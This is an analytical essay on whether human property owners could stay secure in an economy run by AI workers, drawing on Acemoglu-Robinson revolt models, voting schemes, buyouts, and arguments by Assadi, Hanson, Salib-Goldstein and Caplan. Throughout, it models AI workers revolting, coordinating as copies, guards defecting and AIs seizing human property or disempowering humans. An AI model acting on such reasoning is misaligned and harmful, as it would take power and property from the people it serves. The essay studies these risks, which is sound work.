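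The main moral objection to permanent exclusion is that it wrongs a being with political interests. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give the example of Emma, an imaginary emulation of a human brain whose abilities match or exceed a normal adult's. Emma has to live under laws and economic rules she had no part in making. Bradley and Saad argue that a rational agent with her abilities has a significant interest in having a say, so denying her one plausibly wrongs her. Brakel (2026), who opposes AI personhood altogether, reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that one campaign group has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that denied women the vote.

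Shulman and Bostrom reply that copying would justify special rules for humans too. If people could copy themselves, they would expect constitutional changes to stop the richest from winning elections by doing so. Applying the same changes to AIs would not discriminate against them for being machines.

That is a good reason to share votes among copies and limit copying, but a weak reason to exclude AIs permanently. A human who never made a copy would keep a full vote under any such rule, so an AI like Emma that had never made one should too. Very brief instances may be different. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think political personhood is exercised over a whole life, and find it much less clear that an instance lasting several minutes could be a person at all.

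Human voters might prefer to deny AIs the vote anyway. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 50 percent of citizens would want basic protection from harm for digital minds, and only 30 percent would want civil rights beyond that. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar report that since 2022 a dozen US states have considered bills to deny AI systems legal personhood.

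### Reserved seats, vetoes and loyal majorities

If AI workers got the vote, the constitution could reserve seats for humans, as Zimbabwe's first constitution reserved 20 of 100 seats for whites. Twenty seats can't block an ordinary tax bill, so they would protect property only if changing the property rules required more than 80 votes. A human veto over such changes would be simpler and would protect even a very small minority.

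Giving humans a veto would protect them from a tax aimed at them without denying anyone a vote. But a few humans could also use it to block a tax that kept millions of AI workers in existence, and the fewer humans there were, the more cheaply a rich AI could bribe them. The veto would also work only if the majority kept obeying the constitution. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs could help by permanently enforcing a treaty or constitution, with exact copies committed to protecting minority rights, but note that the same technology could enforce tyranny.

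Howells-Whitaker and Lazar raise the possibility that humans and artificial persons could have separate political orders that deal with each other as nations do. Whether humans kept their property would then depend on a treaty instead of a shared election, and the two sides would still have to divide the land and energy that both need.

The most thorough protection would be to build AI workers that want to uphold human privileges, because every instance could then vote without endangering the owners. Shulman and Bostrom point out that many people already think it right to support minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly and the British royal family. They recognise that people would object to engineering human children in this way. But parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to give an AI some preferences. They also think an AI's respect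 for humans could be a "light touch" that causes no inner conflict.

Bradley and Saad are more doubtful. Developers have to train the desired values into a mind like Emma's over a long period, because they can't write them in directly, and the mind can't consent to the training that produces its consent. Testing whether its loyalty is real may also require deceiving it, which makes informed consent hard to obtain. They argue that even an AI that starts out content should be free to reconsider its values, and it might then stop supporting the arrangement. The owners also face a practical danger, since a developer that can build an AI majority that respects human property can also build one that wants to confiscate it.

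### Weighted votes in Prussia and Britain

Giving everyone a vote but making some votes count for more is an old way of protecting the rich. After the revolution of 1848, the king of Prussia introduced a three-class system for electing the lower house of parliament. Officials ranked the men in each district by the direct taxes they paid and divided them into three classes, each of which paid a third of the total. Each class chose the same number of electors, who then chose the deputies. In 1908 the top class contained about 4 percent of voters and the bottom class about 82 percent, so a vote in the top class counted roughly twenty times as much as one in the bottom class. The Social Democrats won nearly a quarter of the votes that year but only 7 of the 443 seats.

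Prussia's three-class voting system lasted from 1849 to 1918. The king promised reform in 1917, during the First World War, but the lower house rejected equal voting the following spring. The system ended only with military defeat and a revolution.

British plural voting was milder and lasted longer. A man who owned qualifying property in several constituencies could vote in each, and graduates of some universities could also vote for a university seat. Before the First World War, around half a million of about eight million voters had more than one vote. In 1906 the House of Lords blocked an attempt to end the practice. Parliament limited each person to two votes in 1918, and a Labour government abolished the extra votes in 1948. Because the extra votes were few, ordinary voters could elect a majority that removed them without a revolution.

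Neither change led to general confiscation. In 1926, 14.5 million Germans voted to take the property of the former ruling princes without payment, but the proposal needed the support of half of all eligible voters and failed. The British government that ended plural voting also nationalised the coal mines and railways and compensated their owners.

A few decades of protection might be less useful to human rentiers in a society of fast minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if expropriations and revolutions kept their historical frequency but happened at digital speed, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. If politics ran a thousand times faster, the 69 years that Prussia's three-class franchise lasted would pass in 25 days.

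Weighting votes by taxes paid would also fail to protect humans when they received little of the total income. In the society of 100, the human would pay half the revenue from a flat tax. That would be enough to fill the top class under the Prussian system, so the human alone would choose a third of the electors. But in the society of a million, the human would share the top class with about 327,000 AI workers, and the extra weight would give almost no protection against a targeted tax.

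## Revolt models: when owners concede, repress or lose everything

AI workers without a vote could still threaten a revolution like the one that ended Prussia's voting system. Acemoglu and Robinson, whose version of the flat tax gave the rates in the earlier examples, use the threat of revolution to explain why rich minorities share power. They published the theory in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), added coups in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) and developed it at length in their 2006 book.

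A small rich elite starts with all the formal power, including the power to set taxes, but the poor occasionally get a chance to organise a revolt. When that happens, the elite can repress them, pay them or give them the vote. In the AI version, humans are the elite and AI workers are the poor.

### When a revolt pays

In the simplest form of the model, a revolt always succeeds. The elite loses everything, the upheaval permanently destroys a fraction μ of all income, and the poor divide the rest. If the rich have a share s of income, the poor have 1 − s before the revolt and 1 − μ after it. They gain from revolt when 1 − μ is larger than 1 − s, which means

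s > μ

This is the revolution constraint. The rich don't need to offer anything as long as a revolt would destroy at least as large a share of income as they receive.

In the society of 100, where s is 0.5, the workers gain from any revolt that destroys less than half of all income. If a revolt destroyed 45 percent, 108.9 of the original 198 would survive, and each worker's income would rise from 1 to 1.10. In the society of a million, where s is 0.01, the workers gain only if a revolt destroys less than 1 percent of income. A 45 percent loss would cut each worker's income to about 0.56, too little to keep the worker running.

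One percent is a strict limit, but a revolt could stay within it. At an interest rate of 5 percent, losing 1 percent of income forever is as bad as stopping the whole economy once for about ten weeks. A quick takeover by workers who already ran the power stations and factories might do less damage than that.

As under a flat tax, a small human share protects the owner only while the workers bear part of the cost. Acemoglu and Robinson also describe a revolt in which the poor keep their own incomes and only those who took part divide the property of the rich. If 1,000 AI workers in the society of a million could seize the human's property by themselves, and 45 percent of its yield was lost, each would gain about 5.6 a year, more than five times its wage. The other workers would gain nothing and might well object. The human's safety would then depend on how many workers the seizure required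 and whether the rest would stop them.

### Getting the poor to act together

A revolt that would benefit all the poor may still not happen, because each person can share the gains and leave the danger to others. Leaders can get around this by persuading people that taking part is worthwhile in itself, paying them whatever the outcome, or keeping the spoils from those who stayed at home. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though the party favoured collective farms. One senior official admitted that the party would otherwise have risked losing the peasants' support.

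Such efforts are hard to sustain, so Acemoglu and Robinson treat the ability to revolt as something that comes and goes. In their 2001 article, the poor are more likely to have this ability in recessions, when they have less to lose.

AI workers might find it easier to revolt together. Copies that cared only about a shared goal would have no reason to leave the risk to one another. Workers with separate interests would still be tempted to do so, but one that expected its owner to delete it next week would have very little to lose by joining.

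### Why owners give up the vote

Suppose the workers in the society of 100 have a chance to revolt, and each would get 1.10 a year from it. The human could offer them the flat tax they would choose, which would give each worker 1.24. They would prefer the tax to a revolt if they believed it would last.

The trouble is that the human sets the tax again next year, when the workers may no longer be able to revolt. If they get that chance only one year in ten, they can expect the transfer this year and in about a tenth of the years after that. Let G be the yearly gain from the transfer, q the chance that the workers can revolt in any given year, and β the value they put on next year's income relative to this year's. The offer is then worth as much to each worker as a steady income of

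1 + [1 − β(1 − q)] × G

With G at 0.24, q at 0.1 and β at 0.95, accepting the offer is worth about 1.04 to the workers. Revolt is worth 1.10, so they turn the offer down.

This is a commitment problem. The human would bind itself to keep paying, because the alternative is losing everything, but it cannot do so while it controls the tax. Giving the workers the vote solves the problem because the people who benefit from the tax now set it. They can then expect 1.24 every year and have no reason to revolt.

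If workers can revolt more often, the vote can become unnecessary. When they can revolt every other year, the same transfer is worth about 1.13, and they accept it. With these figures, they start to accept it when q reaches about 38 percent. Workers who can often punish a broken promise have less need to control the tax themselves.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, while Germany's rulers built a welfare state and kept real power to themselves. The difference is puzzling because Germany had the strongest socialist party in Europe and an unusually well-organised labour movement, while Britain's labour movement was weaker. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the 1832 reform, told parliament that its purpose was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The 1867 reform followed an economic downturn and riots in Hyde Park,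 and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of the increase.

Other explanations also fit parts of this history. The elite's values may have changed, parties may have wanted new voters, or the middle class may have pushed for reform. Grey's reform also left most people without a vote. After 1832 the electorate was only 813,000, in a country of about 24 million. Statistical tests give less support to the idea that votes lead to equality. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) found that democracy raises tax revenue but has no robust effect on inequality.

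### Repression, and who would carry it out

So far the human has had no way to put down a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson add repression, which lets the elite keep power by giving up a fraction κ of its income in each year of danger. This often costs the elite less than democracy. In the society of 100, giving the workers the vote would cost the human about 48 a year forever, while repression has a cost only in years when the workers can revolt. If that happens one year in ten, the human would do better to repress them even if each round cost three years' income.

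In the model, elites therefore extend the vote mainly at middling levels of inequality. The poor don't threaten revolt when incomes are close to equal, and if the rich have a very large share, they would lose too much under democracy and prefer to fight. Acemoglu and Robinson cite El Salvador, Rhodesia and apartheid South Africa as unequal societies whose rulers resisted democracy for decades. They attribute the lack of pressure for democracy in Singapore partly to low inequality.

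Paying the poor to prevent a revolt can also encourage one. If the poor don't know how strong the elite is, they may take the offer as a sign that it is too weak to repress them. An elite that expects this will choose between repressing the poor and giving them the vote.

In a society where AIs do almost all the work, they would also be the soldiers and police, so the owners would have to rely on AIs to put down an AI revolt. Human rulers have faced a similar problem. When the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu ordered the army to crush protests in December 1989, it sided with the protesters, and only the secret police stayed loyal.

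If 9 of the 99 workers were guards that could take the human's property for themselves, losing 45 percent of its yield in the process, each would gain about 6 a year. Keeping them loyal with money alone would cost the human around 54 a year in total, more than giving every worker the vote would. Cheap repression therefore depends on guards that don't want the property, or on separate groups of guards that would stop one another from taking it.

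If developers could build guards that reliably wanted to protect human owners, repression would cost almost nothing. The owners could then refuse both transfers and votes indefinitely, and would have no financial reason to accept a buyout. But their safety would depend on the developers, as it would with a loyal AI electorate.

AI soldiers would also make a concession harder to take back. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 article, heavy redistribution gives the old elite a reason to stage a coup, and very unequal societies may swing between democracy and dictatorship. Their 2000 draft suggests that dividing up assets can end the cycle, because the rich have less to recover by force once wealth is more equal. But the expectation of radical reform can provoke a coup, as it did in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. Human rentiers could hardly stage a coup without AI help. Giving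 AI workers the vote would therefore be a more believable promise than giving it to British labourers was, and humans would have more reason to refuse.

### Workers who can always organise

AI workers might be able to coordinate at any time, by sharing plans instantly and checking that everyone had kept to them. In the model, q would then equal 1. This could be good for the human, whose promise of transfers would be fully credible because the workers could revolt as soon as the transfers stopped. The human could therefore prevent a revolt without ever giving the workers the vote.

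The human would also pay less if the workers could revolt every year. In the society of 100, the human would then have to raise each worker's income to 1.10 every year, at a cost of about 11 a year. If the workers could revolt only every other year, the payments in those years would have to make up for the years without any, and would cost the human about 26 each time, equivalent to a steady 14 a year.

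This holds only if better organisation leaves the damage from a revolt unchanged, but workers who coordinate well could probably take over with less destruction. The table gives the results for the society of 100 when the workers can revolt at any time.

| Share of income a revolt destroys | Worker's income after revolt | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 1.00 or less | Nothing needed |
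| 45% | 1.10 | A flat tax of about 12% |
| 30% | 1.40 | A tax of about 55% on the human alone |
| 20% | 1.60 | No tax would be enough |

When a revolt destroys less than about 38 percent of income, even the flat tax the workers like best gives them less than they could take by force. Giving them the vote would help only if it let them tax the human separately. When a revolt destroys less than 25 percent, even a separate tax can't match what they would gain from revolt, because taxing the human heavily would destroy so much. The human could still hand over the property directly, which would avoid the damage from both the tax and the revolt.

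The balance of power may also change. Suppose AI workers can already threaten a revolt but will be far stronger in ten years. They can accept a moderate payment now, but they can't commit to not demanding everything later. Humans who expected this might repress the AI workers while they still could, even though both sides would prefer a lasting bargain. If the number of AI workers rose slowly, there would be time to adjust the payments, but a software population could double in weeks.

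### Owners with less to fear, and newcomers with more to lose

In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), the political scientist Carles Boix argues that elites accept democracy when they expect it to cost them little. This is more likely when incomes are fairly equal, because the median voter then wants only a low tax, and when the rich can move their wealth out of reach. Acemoglu and Robinson agree about mobile wealth, but they expect the most equal societies to stay undemocratic because nobody there has much to gain by demanding change.

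These theories reach different conclusions about the society of a million. The gap between rich and poor there is enormous, but the workers' preferred flat tax is only 1 percent, so by Boix's reasoning the human could safely give them the vote. In the revolt model, the workers would probably have no means of forcing the human to do so. If the tax were targeted, Boix's reasoning would imply that giving them the vote was unsafe, unless the human could move the property abroad.

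Mobility also affects what the rich do after they lose power. According to Bedasso's *Political transition in a small open economy*, elites with mobile wealth may respond to redistribution by moving their assets abroad instead of staging a coup. Human shareholders might therefore accept an AI electorate, at least while they could move their capital to another state, whereas human landowners would try to prevent one.

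In *Inequality and Democratisation*, the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels disagree with both theories about which fear matters. They argue that people who are getting rich under a dictatorship demand a share of power because they are afraid the state will take what they have. Their model divides society into a landed elite that controls the state, a rising bourgeoisie that earns most of the income from industry, and poor masses who play no political part. The elite taxes the other two groups and keeps the money. If the bourgeoisie wins power, it sets a flat tax on everyone and spends it on public services, from which it benefits at least as much as the elite does.

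Suppose the bourgeoisie earns 100 a year and the elite takes 30 of it. In a partial democracy, the bourgeoisie would pay 10 in tax and get back services worth 10. A rebellion with an even chance of success is then worth 15 a year on average, and makes sense if it costs less than that. If industry doubles, the average gain doubles to 30. The chance of winning also rises, because the bourgeoisie is now richer relative to the elite.

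Growing income inequality can lead to democracy when it comes from a new industry, while more unequal land ownership makes democracy less likely. Ansell and Samuels compare China and Britain using the Gini index, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 1 (one person has everything). China scored only 0.24 in 1880 because nearly everyone was poor. Britain, which democratised, scored 0.51 in 1867, when its middle classes were pulling away from the poor. In their 2014 book, *Inequality and Democratization*, they conclude that democracy arising in unequal societies tends to redistribute less, and that its main supporters under dictatorship are people with high incomes who oppose redistribution. Ansell and Samuels (2018) add that democracy can survive great inequality, as it has in South Africa, because it protects the property of the rich better than dictatorship does.

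Two countries can't settle the matter, especially since nineteenth-century Britain and China differed in many other ways. But this account fits AIs that accumulate wealth better than the revolt model does. An AI worker on a subsistence wage owns nothing the state could take, so it has little reason to want protection and a lot to gain from redistribution. An AI founder or investor has the opposite interests. It would worry about special taxes, licences and bans if humans controlled the state, and would want courts and a legislature that could restrain the government.

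The match is especially close if humans mainly own land and energy while AIs own the new industries. Humans would then correspond to the landed elite, and wealthy AIs to the bourgeoisie. The rules these AIs demanded might also protect human property, particularly if the AIs feared that their own would be seized next. They might also support a franchise that included AIs with property but excluded other AIs.

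The comparison is weakest where it assumes that the masses are politically passive. Ansell and Samuels can leave the masses out of the simplest version of their model because it explains the move to partial democracy, which often came from conflict within the upper classes. The AI masses would outnumber everyone else and might be better organised than any peasantry. Wealthy AIs could also join them against the humans in exchange for protection of their own wealth.

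### Why a buyout can fail

In the society of 100, a revolt that destroys 45 percent of income costs the human 99 a year. The workers together gain 9.9 of that, and the other 89.1 is wasted. A peaceful deal could share out the 89.1 instead. The buyout described earlier, with a compensation rate of 0.6, leaves everyone better off than a revolt would. The human gets bonds that pay 59.4 a year, and each worker ends up with 1.40.

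The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will find deals that benefit both sides. Suppose that smoke from a factory does more harm to a laundry than a filter would cost. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will fit a filter, and if the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry will pay for one. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu asks why political groups so often fail to make such deals and end up with outcomes that are worse for both sides. He answers that they lack an outside enforcer. A court can make the laundry pay for the filter it ordered, but no court can force the group that controls the state to keep its promises.

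Either side could break the buyout deal. Once the workers control the property and the state, they can stop paying the bonds, which raises each worker's income from 1.40 to 2. The human knows this and may refuse to sell. If the human instead keeps control until the workers have paid in full, it can take their money and then cancel the sale. Even if neither side is unusually dishonest, the deal can fail because each expects the other to act in its own interest later.

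Laboratory evidence supports the general point. In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas found that groups reached better outcomes when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when committing meant giving some players' political power to others.

A buyout needs a gain to share, because a transfer from workers to owners makes the workers poorer. In the society of 100, the gain comes from avoiding the damage of a revolt. If the revolt is certain to succeed, the human should accept any compensation rate above 0, and the workers should accept any rate up to 0.9. If it has only a 20 percent chance of success, and a failed attempt costs neither side anything, the human will want at least 0.8, and the workers will pay up to 0.98. A weaker threat therefore leads to higher compensation. With no threat at all, the human will want the full market value, and a deal makes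 sense only if the workers can get more out of the property than the human did.

That last kind of deal could still matter in the society of a million, where a revolt is unlikely to be worthwhile. If AI managers could raise a property's annual yield from 99 to 150, they could pay the old owner 99 and keep 51. But owners can already hire AI managers without selling, so many of these gains might not require a buyout.

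The workers also couldn't compensate the human up front. Paying 60 percent of 1,980 in cash would cost 1,188, or twelve years' wages for each worker, and workers on a subsistence wage have no savings. They could pay in instalments out of the property's income, but the human would then bear the risk of default. Alternatively, a foreign government, a bank or a group of rich AIs could pay the human at once and collect from the workers afterwards. The lender would then bear that risk, and might be better able to absorb a loss.

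The owner can trust deferred payment only if the buyers would lose more by defaulting than they would save. In this example, default would save each worker 0.60 a year. Workers who relied on loans to replace their hardware could easily lose more than that if lenders stopped trusting them. A single poor majority that expected never to borrow again would not face that loss. AIs built to enforce a treaty permanently, which Bostrom and Shulman have suggested, could be the missing outside enforcer, provided that neither side could rewrite them.

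Even a full cash payment is not safe if the same majority can later take it. Suppose the human sells the property for 1,188 and puts the money in a local bank. The workers now control the state, and the sale does not stop them from voting to tax bank deposits that only humans hold. A human who expects this may prefer to fight for the property. The sale is worth making only if the human can move the money abroad, keep a veto over new taxes, or hold the money in a form that the workers would hurt themselves by seizing.

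## The argument that AIs would spare human property to protect their own

In the revolt models, the workers leave the human's property alone only if they would lose too much by taking it or if the human pays them not to. But Guive Assadi, who works for the automation company Mechanize, thinks AIs that own property would not seize what humans own, even if the humans were defenceless and did no work, because the AIs would need other AIs to respect their own property.

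### Why nobody takes Alaska

Assadi regards secure property as a convention that solves a coordination problem, much like driving on the same side of the road. Each owner respects the convention because the others do, and because everyone would be poorer without it. The owners don't have to like each other or be equally strong.

Assadi's example is Alaska, where non-federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for each American who lives elsewhere. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks Americans' concern for Alaskans deters them to some extent, but that the main deterrent is economic. After such a seizure, people everywhere would wonder whether they were next, and would work and invest less. The other states would have Alaska's wealth, but there would be less to buy with it. He cites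 the collapse of the Russian economy after the Bolsheviks nationalised industry as a warning.

A little arithmetic shows how much fear this would take. Suppose that seizing human property also gives each AI worker an extra chance, p, of soon losing everything in a later seizure. The worker's expected income changes from 1 to

(1 − p)/(1 − s)

where s is the human income share, so the seizure is a bad bet whenever p is larger than s. In the society of a million, where s is 0.01, an added risk of just over 1 percent is enough to protect the human. In the society of 100, where s is 0.5, the added risk would have to exceed 50 percent, or 29 percent if the seizure also destroyed 30 percent of all income.

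The argument works only if the AIs have something to lose, which is why Assadi wants to give them wages and property. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (February 2026), Assadi said he expected AIs to earn high wages, invest them and eventually control most property. Such AIs would have good reason to fear a precedent for taking property. His argument is much weaker if copying AIs keeps their wages at subsistence and most of them own nothing.

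### Humans as retirees

Robin Hanson made a similar argument much earlier, in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compared a future full of highly capable robots to a foreign country where someone plans to retire. A retiree would want low prices and protection from theft, and wouldn't care much about the inhabitants' values. Hanson concluded that if robots used the same law among themselves as with humans, human "retirement income" should buy a comfortable life.

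The next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he explained why the robots would keep to that law. He quoted his 1994 essay on uploads, in which he asked why short people don't rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They might succeed, but blond people could be the victims next week. Organising a majority to rob a minority is hard, he argued, and doing it once makes it easier to do again, so everybody has more to fear afterwards. A minority with many ties to the rest of society is especially hard to rob, because its members hear about the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other victims.

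Hanson's book *The Age of Em* calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the new economy, in a passage the economist Bryan Caplan quotes at Econlib (2016). Hanson admits the comparison is imperfect, because workers today expect to retire and ems don't expect to become human. But he thinks retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

Another difficulty, raised in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, is that most people wouldn't want to rob the elderly even if they could get away with it, so the safety of retirees is weak evidence of the power of law. Groups that the majority dislikes, such as criminals and hated minorities, provide a better test. The essay suggests, without data, that law probably protects even these groups from much worse treatment.

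Portugal's treatment of merchants of Jewish descent is one such case. According to a history quoted in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the Inquisition took all its victims' assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreigners who had lent to an imprisoned merchant couldn't recover their loans, so they became reluctant to do business with other Portuguese merchants. The seizures damaged trust just as Hanson and Assadi describe, but they continued. The Inquisition kept the money while other people bore most of the cost, and the king and nobles could do little about it.

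### Could the seizures stop at humans?

Filan doubts that AIs would see the seizure of human property as a precedent for seizing their own. An American who robs Alaskans is robbing people much like himself, but humans in an AI economy would differ from everyone else in producing nothing. AIs could agree to take property only from those who do no useful work, so an AI with a job would have no reason to worry. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* anticipates this problem, noting that if a clear enough boundary separates the victims from everyone else, the seizure may look like a special case that nobody could easily repeat.

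Assadi replies that working AIs will not always be useful. He imagines three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability. The A AIs have jobs today, but better models will eventually replace them. The A AIs will then have savings and no work, like the humans, so they should oppose any rule that lets workers rob those who don't work.

This reply works only if AI progress continues long after humans stop being useful and the AIs expect to live on after they become obsolete themselves. An AI whose owner will delete it as soon as a better model arrives won't need property to retire on. Filan also suggests that developers might keep upgrading AIs so that they never become obsolete. Assadi answers that humans might be able to upgrade themselves too, although Filan expects this to be harder.

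Some AIs might be so capable that they don't fear being replaced. Filan imagines a case where these AIs do 60 percent of the work, lesser AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi thinks that if the top AIs robbed the humans, the lesser AIs would worry about being next and might go on strike. Filan responds that the top AIs could get rid of the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answers that the lesser AIs could destroy those computers first, and that the top AIs would have to build small, cheap models again because the economy would still need them for repetitive work.

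Bostrom and Shulman give a reason to agree with Filan. An invader who massacres a human population destroys much of what makes a country productive, but an attacker who replaces digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can capture their output. The lesser AIs could deter such an attacker by threatening to go on strike or sabotage the hardware, but only if they could act before they were replaced.

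*Might law save us from uncaring AI* recommends making humans safer by blurring the line between humans and AIs, with a wide variety of robots and human-robot mixtures, trade and friendships between them, and one legal system for all. Assadi adds that denying AIs rights would give them a reason to unite against humans, as slaves have sometimes united against free people. He doesn't otherwise expect the natural division to be AIs against humans, since most obvious divisions in the world never lead to war, and coalitions might include both humans and AIs.

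This advice conflicts with several political protections that humans might want. A human veto, reserved seats, a franchise limited to humans and a separate human state would each put the distinction between humans and AIs into law. They might prevent AIs from voting to take human property, but make it easier for AIs to agree on whose property to take by force.

### One dominant AI, or many that act as one

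Much of Assadi's remaining worry is about a lone superintelligence, for which he makes an exception. He told Filan that he put the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

AIs that could coordinate almost perfectly would be nearly as dangerous, because they would no longer need a convention to coordinate. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that millions of copies of the first human-level AI would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals.

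Assadi doubts that different kinds of AI could do the same. Each would know things it couldn't safely reveal and would have trouble binding its future self. Showing one another their code wouldn't solve these problems, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. The AIs could build another AI to enforce their agreements, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

Even if AIs coordinate far better than humans, Assadi thinks they might leave humans alone. Amazon is much better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it doesn't take his stock. But human police and courts protect the ice cream seller, while human rentiers would have to rely on AIs for both.

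Assadi also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948. The clearest exception he knows is Tasmania, where British colonists killed many of the native people in the early nineteenth century and sent the survivors to a penal colony. The colonists had far more advanced technology, and the two groups had never shared a legal system. He therefore thinks humans will be safest if AIs become powerful gradually while already owning property under human law.

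### Protection through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have property rights, but they expect trade to keep the peace. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and AIs can either attack or ignore each other. An attack aims to disable the other side permanently. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace.

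A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI develops a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from an attack.

This total gives future exchanges the same value as present ones. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but heavy discounting would change the result. If each exchange is worth a fraction r less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/r, which is more than 5,000 only if r is below 0.06 percent. Daily exchanges would meet this condition at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, but not at 45 percent unless the gains from trade also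 grew.

Each side would also have to trust the other. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it tries to trade, so both sides might still attack.

Salib and Goldstein cite studies of human conflicts that support their general point. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

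But trade offers little protection to pure rentiers. Salib and Goldstein concede that if humans have nothing to offer, these rights "will generate no human safety". They expect human labour to remain useful for a long time, because AIs may find their own time too valuable to spend on tasks that humans can do. Humans could also sell resources to AIs, but that would protect them only until the resources were sold. A landlord could rent out land indefinitely, but AIs could seize the land and use it without paying rent. Assadi's argument applies to humans whose labour is worthless, and he considers this one of the main differences between the two proposals.

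### A small risk repeated many times

Even if each generation of AIs had good reasons to leave human property alone, a small risk of expropriation in each generation could add up over many generations. Caplan raised this objection to *The Age of Em*, in which ems run so fast that they experience millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the risk would be around 40 percent per human year.

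That figure implies about 100 generations a year. The chance that humans escape expropriation for n generations is 0.995^n, which is 61 percent after 100 generations (one year) and under 1 percent after 1,000 (ten years). The table shows the effect of a lower risk.

| Risk per generation | Chance of escaping for 100 generations | 1,000 generations | 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
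| 0.05% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.005% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

At this speed, humans would have a 90 percent chance of keeping their property for 50 years only if the risk of losing it were at most about one in 47,000 per generation.

In an exchange published at Econlib, Hanson replied that "a reasonable hope" was not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two that the age of em might last. Caplan answered that, by his argument, disaster was likely after only one year. By his own figures, it becomes more likely than not during the second year. Caplan doesn't expect this, because he thinks employers would choose the most docile people to copy. Bostrom and Shulman, who also worry about upheavals at digital speed, conclude that human security would require "ultra-stable peace".

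Caplan's calculation assumes that the risk is the same for every generation and that each generation's choice is independent of the others. Suppose instead that AIs are equally likely to be a kind that never expropriates humans or a kind with a 1 percent risk of doing so in each generation. The risk from the first generation is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that humans avoid expropriation for 1,000 generations is about 50 percent instead of 0.7 percent. Humans who had gone 500 generations without expropriation could be more than 99 percent sure that the AIs were the safe kind.

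The risk might also fall over time, because each generation that respects property gives the next more reason to expect that others will. If the risk started at 0.5 percent and each generation's risk was 1 percent smaller than the last, humans would have about a 61 percent chance of keeping their property forever. A shrinking human share of income would also lower the risk, since there would be less to gain from taking human property.

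Filan worries, however, that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take something from humans, and that once one had done so, the rest would have less reason to hold back. At that rate, at least one of 1,000 independent AIs would almost certainly try. Assadi finds this "somewhat concerning" and suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* similarly describes law as a very large group's commitment to side with whoever is being robbed. Human safety would then depend more on how the other AIs responded to an attempted theft than on whether one occurred.

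### Taxes and forced sales

A majority can take a lot from a minority without frightening other owners. The federal government taxes Alaskans every year, and this doesn't make people in Ohio fear losing their houses. A tax targeted at humans would be more alarming, but if its terms were clear, AI owners could see that it didn't apply to them. AIs that owned factories could also support a heavy tax on land. If that tax equalled the rent a data centre would pay for the same plot, a human who owned only a house might have to sell it, even though nobody had broken any property rules.

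The fear that their own property would be taken next could therefore lead AIs to tax humans heavily instead of leaving them alone. In the society of 100, seizing everything would raise each worker's income from 1 to 2, while a permanent targeted tax of 40 percent would raise it to 1.4, ignoring any economic damage. The two would be equally attractive if the workers believed that a seizure carried a 30 percent risk of later losing everything and the tax carried no such risk.

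Assadi also accepts that pressuring a group into giving up part of its property can be rational. His example is Thomas Jefferson's plan for Native American tribes to adopt modern farming, which Assadi says might have required only a tenth of their land. The government would then take most of the rest in return for ploughs and training, and would recognise the tribes' borders around what remained. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and thinks it made economic sense, though he doesn't claim it was just.

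Andrew Jackson's government broke its treaties with the Cherokees and other tribes and forced them to move west. According to Assadi, this made tribes elsewhere less willing to negotiate and worsened a series of costly wars. He blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers off Cherokee land. An AI majority could make similar mistakes, and he doesn't rule out nationalist movements among AIs.

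AIs that expected to become obsolete would have reason to prefer Jefferson's approach to Jackson's. They might even want humans to receive a good price, since newer AIs could later buy them out under the same rules.

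## Statistical studies of inequality, the vote and redistribution

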